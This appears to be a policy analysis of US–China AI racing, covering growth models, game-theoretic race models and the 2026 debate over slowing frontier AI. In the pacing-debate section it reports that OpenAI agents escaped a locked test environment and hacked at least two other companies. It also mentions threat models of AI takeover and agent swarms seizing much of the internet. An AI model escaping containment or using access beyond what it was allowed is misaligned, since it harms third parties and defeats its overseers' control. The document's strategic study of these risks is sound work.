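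The widening depends on the assumption that each country grows only from its own output and knowledge. If knowledge flowed freely, both countries' growth would depend on their combined output. If the leader again started at 2 and the follower at 1, with both initially growing at 10 per cent, the leader would still reach 20 after nine years, but the follower would reach 10. Growth would speed up just as much, but the ratio would stay at 2.

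Slow copying would not be enough to keep the ratio there. In the table, the follower is always ten years behind the leader on the same path, and it falls further behind in size because growth is greater in each decade than in the one before. Davidson gives a more realistic case, in which an economy 50 per cent larger than another is about 14 years ahead at 3 per cent growth. With the same 14-year gap and output doubling every two years, the larger economy would be 128 times the size of the smaller. To stay competitive, a follower has to shorten its delay as fast as growth speeds up.

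### Trade, copying and space

Davidson considers several objections, starting with trade. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If all the other countries traded with each other, they would form a larger economy and grow faster. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

He thinks a leader in AI could reach that level. Britain's share of world output rose from 1 to 8 per cent between 1500 and 1900, and a similar rise relative to everyone else would give the United States 72 per cent or China 67 per cent. This is weak evidence, because Britain took four centuries and it is much easier to multiply a share of 1 per cent than one of 25 per cent. A bloc could more plausibly reach that level, but only if its members all stayed together. The United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already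 produce just over half of world output between them.

No country can make everything it needs. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade could cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. He argues, though, that a leader could separate its economy gradually, and that a country expecting to double its output every year might accept a short setback. But the setback could last much longer than he suggests if the leader had to reinvent ASML's chipmaking machines.

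Davidson thinks the most convincing objection is that rivals could copy the leader's technology. They can take apart a robot or a chip, train on a model's answers, or learn from an announcement that something is possible. The leader's own companies would also spread its technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling abroad, for example by helping German manufacturers build better robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban many profitable sales and accept lower output for some time.

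But copying could become harder. An AI company might keep its best models to itself and use them to replace the employees who now take its secrets to other firms. If only the leader had very capable AI, it could develop a new product before human engineers elsewhere had understood the old one. If the follower's AI were nearly as good, it would speed up copying too. So a gap of a few months in AI models might determine how quickly other technologies spread.

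Davidson also asks whether members of a dominant bloc would fear that some of them might later do the same to the others. A shared ideology or binding commitments could reassure them, and a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

A country might also make its lead permanent by expanding into space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest would have almost unlimited room to grow. If each country took a share in proportion to its economy, an existing lead could become permanent, though this would not create dominance. Without expansion into space, the leader would eventually run out of new technology to discover, and others would catch up. Davidson leaves open whether the first country to arrive could take nearly everything.

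He tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He considers a coalition led by the United States, built on today's chip controls, the most likely way to do this. He sets military questions aside, which matters because economic size does not by itself bring control. The American economy is more than ten times the size of Russia's, but Russia's nuclear weapons still deter the United States from imposing its will.

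### How far AI speeds up AI research

AI already does much of the work at the leading laboratories. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by its human research staff. OpenAI also said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the priorities, and over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

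In the November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models. The research organisation METR, which tests publicly available models, has found that their ability to do AI research is improving rapidly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

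More work by AI does not necessarily mean that progress keeps speeding up. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when it would do so without any growth in staff or chips:

return to research × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI ability > 1

The paper puts the return to research at about 1, because research inputs and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. It estimates that better algorithms add about 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index each time their efficiency is multiplied by 2.7. On these estimates, the condition holds if each extra point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive.

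The actual figure seems to be about 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was little proof that AI helped engineers. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them four times as productive, which is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. They would have had to become about nine times as productive to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is probably too high, since it comes from the engineers' own impressions. But they also expect the effect to be increasing, and the 9 per cent is an average over more than a year.

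Forecasters in a pilot study cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) saw only an 18 per cent chance of six years of progress happening in two, even if AI came to outperform human researchers on month-long projects. By contrast, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) predicts that AI will take over most AI research within a few years, and warns that an intelligence explosion could severely weaken the checks that states place on each other's power.

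Suppose automated research triples the speed of American progress, and China gets the same tools eight months later. During those eight months, the United States makes two years' worth of progress at the old speed. China then speeds up too, so the gap stops growing, but it is three times as large as before. If each advance sped up the next, the gap would keep growing. If good ideas became harder to find, progress would slow at the frontier and China could catch up.

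A shortage of compute is one of the strongest reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion, because AI researchers still need chips to test their ideas. It is also a reason to think an American lead could last, since the United States has several times as much compute as China. But that lead would depend on keeping the advantage in chips, so it would be easier to lose than one that sustained itself.

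### Signs of a lasting lead

Sytsma recommends tracking the strength of the feedback rather than the size of the lead, by measuring learning from use, the spread of deployment and reinvestment in hardware. Progress in automated research and the speed of copying matter at least as much.

| What to measure | What would suggest a lasting lead | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lag between the best American and Chinese models | It lengthens over several generations while AI does more of the research | 4 to 8 months in most 2026 estimates, against an average of 7 in 2023–2025 |
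| Gain in research productivity per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | It stays above 15 per cent | About 9 per cent, according to Cunningham and colleagues |
| Research that agents do alone | They also choose what to study and judge the results | 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks at OpenAI, with people still setting priorities |
| Income spent on hardware | The leader reinvests several per cent of its output, and the follower cannot match it | Spending on cloud infrastructure was about 0.4 per cent of world output in 2025, according to Sytsma |
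| Learning from use | Models with more customers improve faster than others with similar compute | No good public figures |

So far, the lag shows no sign that the lead is self-reinforcing. It has not lengthened since 2023, although American laboratories have used much more AI in their research. Copying and the practice of keeping the strongest models private may be hiding part of the effect. Progress inside a laboratory could accelerate for months before the change appeared in a comparison of released models.

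Cunningham and colleagues therefore list figures that AI companies could publish without giving away their methods. They would most like to know how fast algorithms are improving, how companies divide their research spending between people, data and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Almost no public information exists on how much compute goes to AI that does research, although OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of compute it devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. OpenAI has called for a law requiring AI companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI. Such figures would also help rival governments, which could otherwise mistake ordinary progress in each other's laboratories for the start of a permanent lead.

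## Working out whether rivals must race

A government that mistakes a rival's ordinary progress for the start of a permanent lead may speed up as a precaution, which gives the rival the same reason to speed up. Political scientists studied this dynamic long before AI, mostly in arms races. They found that some rivals race because each is better off racing whatever the other does, while others race only because they do not trust each other.

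### The security dilemma

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, pointed out that the steps a state takes to make itself safer often make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours, but the large navy Britain needed to protect its shipping could also raid any coast and cut off any country's trade, whatever the British intended. AI raises the same difficulty, because a model that finds weaknesses in a country's own networks so that engineers can repair them can also find weaknesses in a rival's.

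The dilemma is mild for a state that could survive being cheated, because it can wait to see what its rival does. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was safe behind the sea and could ignore most disturbances on the Continent, while Austria had strong neighbours on several sides and felt it had to respond early. When American officials debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the United States was strong enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would make catastrophe almost certain. Much of the present argument about AI is also about how bad it would be to come second.

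According to *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, the dilemma is also milder when defending is easier than attacking and when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Defensive and offensive AI are hard to tell apart because the same model can do both jobs. Analysts disagree about whether AI will favour attack. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite fears that AI could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, but also the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures would defeat these methods.

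### The commitment problem

In 1995 Fearon described a problem that remains even if two states know everything about each other's strength and intentions. Suppose they are competing for a prize worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 20 in the fighting, whoever won. Fighting is then worth 30 on average to each state, so both prefer to divide the prize peacefully and get 50 each.

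Now suppose one of them will soon have a weapon that raises its chance of winning to 90 per cent. Its rival could then expect only 10 from a war, minus the 20 it would lose by fighting, so the stronger state could demand the whole 100 without a fight. It can promise today to keep the equal split, which both would prefer to war, but nobody could hold it to that promise later. The state about to fall behind therefore does better to attack now.

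In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) count preventive war among the dangers of an AI race, especially if the leading country cannot credibly promise not to use its AI to dominate others. Such promises are hard to make because political leaders cannot bind their successors, as Jervis noted. But Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China, both nuclear-armed, going to war over seemingly harmless research. They think a government might still take the risk if it saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

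### Two games with different answers

Game theorists use two simple games to describe a choice between racing and restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing whatever the other does, though both would rather hold back together than race each other. In an assurance game, each side prefers restraint if it trusts the other to hold back, and racing if it does not. The assurance game is also called the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag only by working together. If one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing.

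A small model shows how the two games are related. Two powers compete for a prize V. They share it equally if both hold back or both race, and a power that races alone takes it all. Racing can cause a disaster in which each loses D, with probability r₁ if one power races and r₂ if both do. The table gives one power's expected result when V is 100 and D is 200, for a low-danger case (r₁ = 0.1, r₂ = 0.2) and a high-danger case (r₁ = 0.3, r₂ = 0.4).

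| What happens | Result | Low danger | High danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | V/2 | 50 | 50 |
| It races alone | V − r₁D | 80 | 40 |
| Both race | V/2 − r₂D | 10 | −30 |
| It holds back alone | −r₁D | −20 | −60 |

When the danger is low, the two powers face a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is better for each whatever its rival does (80 against 50 if the rival holds back, 10 against −20 if it races), so both race and get 10, though both would get 50 if they held back. When the danger is high, they face an assurance game, in which each power does better to match its rival. Holding back is better if the rival holds back (50 against 40), and racing is better if the rival races (−30 against −60).

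Restraint is the best answer to restraint if V/2 > V − r₁D, which simplifies to

r₁D > V/2

In words, the expected damage from a lone race must exceed the extra half of the prize that a lone racer wins. Racing is the best answer to racing if V/2 − r₂D > −r₁D, or

V/2 > (r₂ − r₁)D

Here half the prize must exceed the damage a power adds by joining a race already under way. Racing is the best response to racing in both games, so they differ in whether r₁D exceeds V/2.

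The table shows that greater danger can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and a smaller prize can do the same. With the high dangers and a prize of 150, racing alone brings 90 and joint restraint 75, so the powers are in a prisoner's dilemma. At any prize between 40 and 120, they are in an assurance game. Below 40, each does better to hold back even if the other races. With the low dangers, a smaller prize can end the prisoner's dilemma but never creates an assurance game, because the second racer adds as much danger as the first.

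An assurance game can still end in a race. In the high-danger column, a power that holds back gains 10 compared with racing if its rival also holds back, but loses 30 if the rival races. It should therefore hold back only if it is more than 75 per cent sure that its rival will too. An agreement needs less trust when a lead is worth less. If the prize were 80 instead of 100, the threshold would fall to 50 per cent.

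Rivals can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma if they play it repeatedly. Suppose each power holds back until the other races, then races in every later round. When the danger is low, cheating brings 80 once and then 10 in every later round, instead of 50 each time. Cheating leaves a power worse off if each round counts for at least 43 per cent as much as the one before. The threat of racing in later rounds fails if one round decides everything, so cooperation is harder if the powers believe that the first country to reach some level of AI wins permanently.

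Both games leave out a great deal. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that they are usually inadequate models of international conflict and that scholars need better ones of how states enforce agreements. A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis quotes, shows how easily the choice of which options to compare can determine the conclusion. It favoured building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, after comparing what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built one, but it left out the case in which neither did.

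### How much caution a race leaves

Developers choose how much testing and other safety work to do, often without knowing how close their rivals are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds the first AI. That team succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

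If no team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses

s = μ / (en)

or complete safety if the result is above 1. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1, s is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. The formulas in the paper give the other risks in this table.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
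|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity between teams makes the race safer in every case. A larger μ also makes it safer, because skill then matters more and a team gains less by cutting corners. More teams usually make the race more dangerous. Surprisingly, so does teams' knowledge of their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a team that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

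Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, showed that the harm from openness depends partly on an assumption in that model, that the team with the better score always wins. They gave the weaker side a chance:

probability that state i wins = 1 / (1 + e^−m(kᵢ − kⱼ))

In this formula, e is the mathematical constant, k is capability minus safety, and m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning if m is 1 and 98 per cent if m is 40. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because a small cut in safety then greatly raises the chance of winning. In the main example, which assumes high enmity, openness is safer than secrecy if m is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. States compete less if they learn they are far apart and harder if they learn they are close.

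Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with examples from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The Americans could not check this and thought they were far behind, so they built missiles quickly. By 1961 they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 illustrates the opposite effect. It set off a race by showing openly that the two countries were close in space technology. These cases illustrate the theory but do not test it, because the researchers chose them to fit.

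Publishing figures on automated AI research should therefore help while nobody knows which research will lead to much more capable AI, since a rival then has less to gain from cutting safety slightly. Once the remaining steps are clear, publishing could make a close race worse. Atomic bomb research went through such a change. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing their results. By 1942 the American government could forecast when it would have a bomb, and it greatly increased spending.

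### When safer technology invites more risk

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that safety research can make a race more dangerous. In their model, two states learn about a technology over time. At each step a state can wait, use a cautious version or use the most powerful version it knows how to build. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1, where e is enmity. Because e is below 1, both states always consider a disaster worse than losing.

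In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. If each use of the most powerful version has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, each state waits until it has learned to use that version safely. Below about 17 per cent, both use it at every stage. Lowering the chance from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make each use safer but the whole race more dangerous. Lowering it further reduces the danger, because the states are already taking the risk and cannot respond by taking more. For the same reason, safety research is also more likely to help when enmity is high.

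The distance between the two states also matters. Stafford and colleagues compare them to runners near the end of a race. A runner far behind gives up, and one who is level can win without cheating, but one slightly behind may be able to win only by cutting a corner. In the model, a capable follower with high enmity toward the leader can therefore be more dangerous than one that has caught up. If enmity is low or the follower is weak, a close race is more dangerous.

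Most 2026 estimates put China four to eight months behind, so it could be either a capable follower or a near-equal, depending on how much a few months matter. The model does not justify helping China catch up, and Stafford and colleagues warn against using their result that way. They prefer reducing enmity, which never increases the danger in their model. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) suggests a different bargain, in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This pact can be self-enforcing, but if the rewards of leading are high, it works only for some sizes of gap.

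### How bad must loss of control be?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Each state can either pause to make its AI completely safe or race. Racing increases a state's chance of winning, but if it wins, it has a 15 per cent risk of losing control of its AI. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does. If the winner loses control, both states lose C, which can be much larger than 1.

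The table follows from their formulas for two evenly matched states. A small advantage matters a lot in the first two rows, and luck matters more in the last row.

| Situation | A state pauses if its rival pauses | A state pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything (W = 1) | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Loser keeps some benefit (W = 0.7) | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
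| Winner takes everything, more luck | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |

Between the two limits in each row, the states are in an assurance game. If the winner takes everything, they need only think that loss of control would be more than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, not that it would be infinitely bad. An unequal race is harder to stop. If the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both pause, it will readily join a pause, but the follower will join only if C is above 3.6.

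These limits depend heavily on the 15 per cent figure, which the paper takes from surveys of expert opinion. Two members of the team work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. Rendall and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, but most of their evidence is from 2023 and 2024, when governments signed declarations and founded safety institutes. They also quote Trump's recent slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

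### The case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but set out the reasoning behind it in four steps:

- Developers can build AGI soon.
- Whoever controls it first will be able to dominate everyone else.
- A country's security therefore depends on who that is.
- A rival is already racing or soon will be.

In *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that attracted attention in Washington, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". That year a commission advising Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Supporters also argue that getting AGI sooner would bring its enormous benefits sooner, and that safety researchers need powerful models to study and to help with their work. The argument has also shaped domestic politics. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a House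 Republican as saying "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence", and describes how such language works against regulation.

The small model can include the fear of a rival's victory. Suppose that a power which holds back while its rival races loses a further 40, because the winner dominates it. When danger is high, holding back alone now brings −100, while racing against a racing rival still brings −30, so the case for racing is strong if the rival is certain to race. But if the rival holds back, joint restraint still brings 50 and racing alone brings 40. A power that trusts its rival should still hold back, though it now has to be 87.5 per cent sure that the rival will do the same, up from 75 per cent.

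### The case against racing

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify a race are reasons to avoid one. If superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and if states care above all about survival, a race would make war between great powers more likely. The paper also expects a race to increase the danger of losing control of AI and to undermine liberal democracy. It concludes that the United States and China face a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma. War and loss of control would harm both countries, so the risk of either can deter both from racing. Beijing has little reason to worry about damage to liberal democracy, so that danger is a weaker basis for an agreement.

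Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, joint restraint 3, a joint race 2 and holding back alone 0. They lower the joint race to 1 because of its dangers. They then lower racing alone to 3, because spies could steal the leader's model, rivals could sabotage its work, and a small lead might not bring dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer always the better choice.

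That is true only in the strict sense. On their final numbers, racing is worth as much as restraint if the rival holds back (3 each) and more if the rival races (1 against 0), so a government never does worse by racing. Their argument holds only if racing alone is worth less than joint restraint. It would be worth less if they also subtracted the danger that a lone racer creates for itself, as the small model does.

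They give good reasons to think the danger is considerable. AI that does what its owners want would prevent only one of the five catastrophes they list, a takeover by AI with goals of its own. Criminals or dictators could still misuse it, and a rival could start a preventive war. Rapid change could overwhelm institutions, and people could hand over power bit by bit because they have to keep up with competitors. If each of the five had an independent 5 per cent chance, the chance of at least one would be about 23 per cent.

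Racing also weakens the safety work its supporters rely on. A test that finds a dangerous ability is of little use if stopping would put the developer too far behind its rivals. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it. Laws and international agreements also take time, and AI can do little to speed them up.

Supporters can answer that a rival's racing already creates most of the danger, so joining in adds little. In the small model, this means that r₂ is close to r₁, and the answer is correct if the rival will race no matter what. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that no rival is certain to race, and that one government's racing can persuade another to start. Racing now and negotiating later may also be unwise. In the games described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*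 (2024), when people played American and Chinese leaders realistically, they often ended up negotiating near the finish, but usually ran out of time before reaching a satisfactory arrangement.

### Whether China is racing

The case for racing depends on the claim that China is racing, which several researchers reject. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as acting mainly to reach AGI before others, and argued in 2025 that nobody was doing so. Their evidence was that governments were investing relatively little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries, and many frontier models were open-weight. They also cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither China's public statements nor its known investments suggested a race to AGI. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still thought China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence. China's "AI Plus" plan,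 which sets targets for spreading AI through the economy, fits that view.

There is some evidence on the other side. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute pointed to Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. But this is one company's plan and doesn't show what the government has decided. Some of the signs from 2025 have also weakened. Alibaba now keeps more of its models closed, and Beijing has drafted export restrictions on 23 AI technologies. But a government that wanted only to protect its industries could do the same.

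China can therefore compete hard in chips, robots and the use of AI without racing to AGI, though an American race to AGI could give it a reason to join. However, a secret Chinese programme might leave few public traces, so the lack of evidence for one cannot make Washington 75 per cent sure that China is not racing, let alone 87.5 per cent.

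## Restraint without an agreement: slowing down alone and threatening sabotage

A power that cannot get an agreement, or does not trust its rival to keep one, can slow down its own AI and accept a smaller lead, or it can threaten to sabotage any rival project that gets too close to superintelligence. Americans argued about slowing down throughout the second half of 2026. Deterrence by sabotage is still a proposal, although its supporters think rivals will end up practising it even if they don't plan to.

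### How long the leader can wait

Suppose the leader is due to reach some dangerous level of AI L months before the follower. If the leader delays itself by D months, and other measures delay the follower by E months, then

remaining lead = L + E − D

If the leader is six months ahead and nothing slows the follower, a two-month delay cuts the lead to four months. The effect is the same whether the leader stops for two months or works at half speed for four. A one-year delay would put the leader six months behind. It would stay ahead only if chip controls or better security delayed the follower by more than six months.

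Dario Amodei used this arithmetic in an earlier interview with ChinaTalk. He accepted the argument that China would jump ahead if the United States simply slowed down, so he proposed building a lead through export controls and then using part of it. If the United States were two years ahead, he suggested, it might use six months to make its AI safe and still be 18 months ahead. Most 2026 estimates put the lead at four to eight months, so the same six-month delay would use up most or all of it.

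The formula also assumes that the follower does not copy the leader's work. If spies steal the finished model, both countries have it at once, however carefully the leader prepared. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" because the laboratories are not on course to keep out a hostile state. He would use some of the time gained to improve their security. But copying can also help the leader, because an American delay would leave China with less to copy, as tilmanr and Schaeffer pointed out.

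Parrack thinks the United States has room to slow down because its real advantage is in compute, which he puts at nine to one. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal ability. On these figures, research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. An American laboratory that had used up its whole lead could therefore match its Chinese counterpart's speed with less than a third of its compute, and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

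The same advantage applies to using AI. If China put half its compute into research and one American laboratory matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute as China left for everything else (8.5 units against 0.5). American laboratories compete, so each would want to match China, but if four of them did, the United States would still have 14 times as much left. But the argument depends on export controls that have leaked before, and having many more copies of a model may not make up for a rival's better one in fields such as cyber security.

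Slowing down may also lose less time than it seems to. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back weeks to months in 2026, and that a steadier pace might have avoided some of the delay.

### The pacing debate of 2026

The debate grew out of several alarming events. In June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of its code. In July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers.

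A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that 1,386 of them eventually signed. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing AI development, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

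Amodei went further on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's might be able to take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

- Companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
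- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance.

Amodei believes that an extra year or two of work on alignment (making AI act as its developers intend) could greatly reduce the danger. He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them.

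The essay also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to stop smuggling and remote access. Beijing took more notice of these requests than of the slowdown. China's Foreign Ministry dismissed Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead as fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry saw the essay as proof that the United States wanted technological hegemony. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on technology policy, objected that Amodei was trying to widen the American lead while admitting that he would eventually need China's cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

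### A waiting period and its effect

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which Amodei published at the end of November 2026, outlines a law for frontier AI companies. Its most original part is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company may not use a much stronger new model to help build later ones. The law would also require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block training or releases that were too dangerous. Amodei still opposes a complete stop, partly because authoritarian states "must not" be the first to build very powerful AI.

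Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving AI. It also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

Researchers have estimated how much time these measures would gain. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that models how AI might speed up its own development. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

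| Measure | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of one model starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days, to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 2 weeks, to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 37 days, to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days, to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
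| 60-to-90-day wait for each new model | 2 months, to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 60-to-90-day wait for each new model | 3.5 to 5 months, to AI that can do nearly all office work | Lifland |

The six-week delay gains so little because Anthropic's research continues, so the later training run can use better methods. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay. A waiting period gains more because it applies to every new AI model, and the delays add up. Progress still continues because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only a little weaker. The two sets of estimates agree partly because they come from the same model, and Lifland stresses that his are very uncertain.

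Critics who worry most about loss of control found the proposals much too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the September plan to driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. After the November essay, he changed the 50 to 85. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence is six generations of models away, in which case six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks.

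Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time safety needs. He thinks it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe, far longer than the American lead. He therefore thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China was determined to race, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

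If only American companies observed the 60-day wait and nothing slowed China, the 126 days would also use up all of a four-month American lead and about half of an eight-month one. They would still provide only a third of the year that Amodei hopes for at a minimum. He can reach that year only if China slows down too, willingly or not.

Amodei more or less expects this. On December 6 he wrote that the United States should pause only if China did too, which he thought worth trying for although the chance was "very low" (AsiaOne, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too*, 2026). He thought it more realistic that export controls and better security would hold China back while the Communist Party limited Chinese AI for fear of losing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage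 to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. Amodei backs three bills in Congress meant to restrain China.

### Objections in Washington

Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that an established company was trying to shape the rules to suit itself. The criticism has some merit for licensing and audits, which cost small companies proportionately more than large ones. It fits the waiting period less well, because that would mainly affect companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. A rule can also be good even if it benefits the company proposing it, and Lifland, who does not work for an AI company, wants a longer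 wait than Amodei.

Trump's objection is about China. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, defends Trump's view that winning comes first. The White House has been more willing to support measures that would barely slow development. Amodei notes that the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence supports industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

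The argument that a country would lose its lead by slowing down is reasonable against a long pause by one country, but weaker against a delay of a few weeks, which would leave most of even a four-month lead intact. People who make this argument also have to explain why the lead is worth keeping if the leader never uses any of it. Amodei originally argued that staying ahead would give the United States time for safety.

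### What slowing down alone does to the chances of a deal

A one-sided slowdown by the United States gives China part of what it would want from an agreement without requiring anything in return. If the United States would slow down anyway, China has less reason to accept inspections or limits. Lifland hopes for the opposite effect, that a pause requiring real sacrifice would convince Beijing that Washington is not trying to win by a trick. A pause would be more convincing than a 14-day wait, but the United States would also lose more if it failed.

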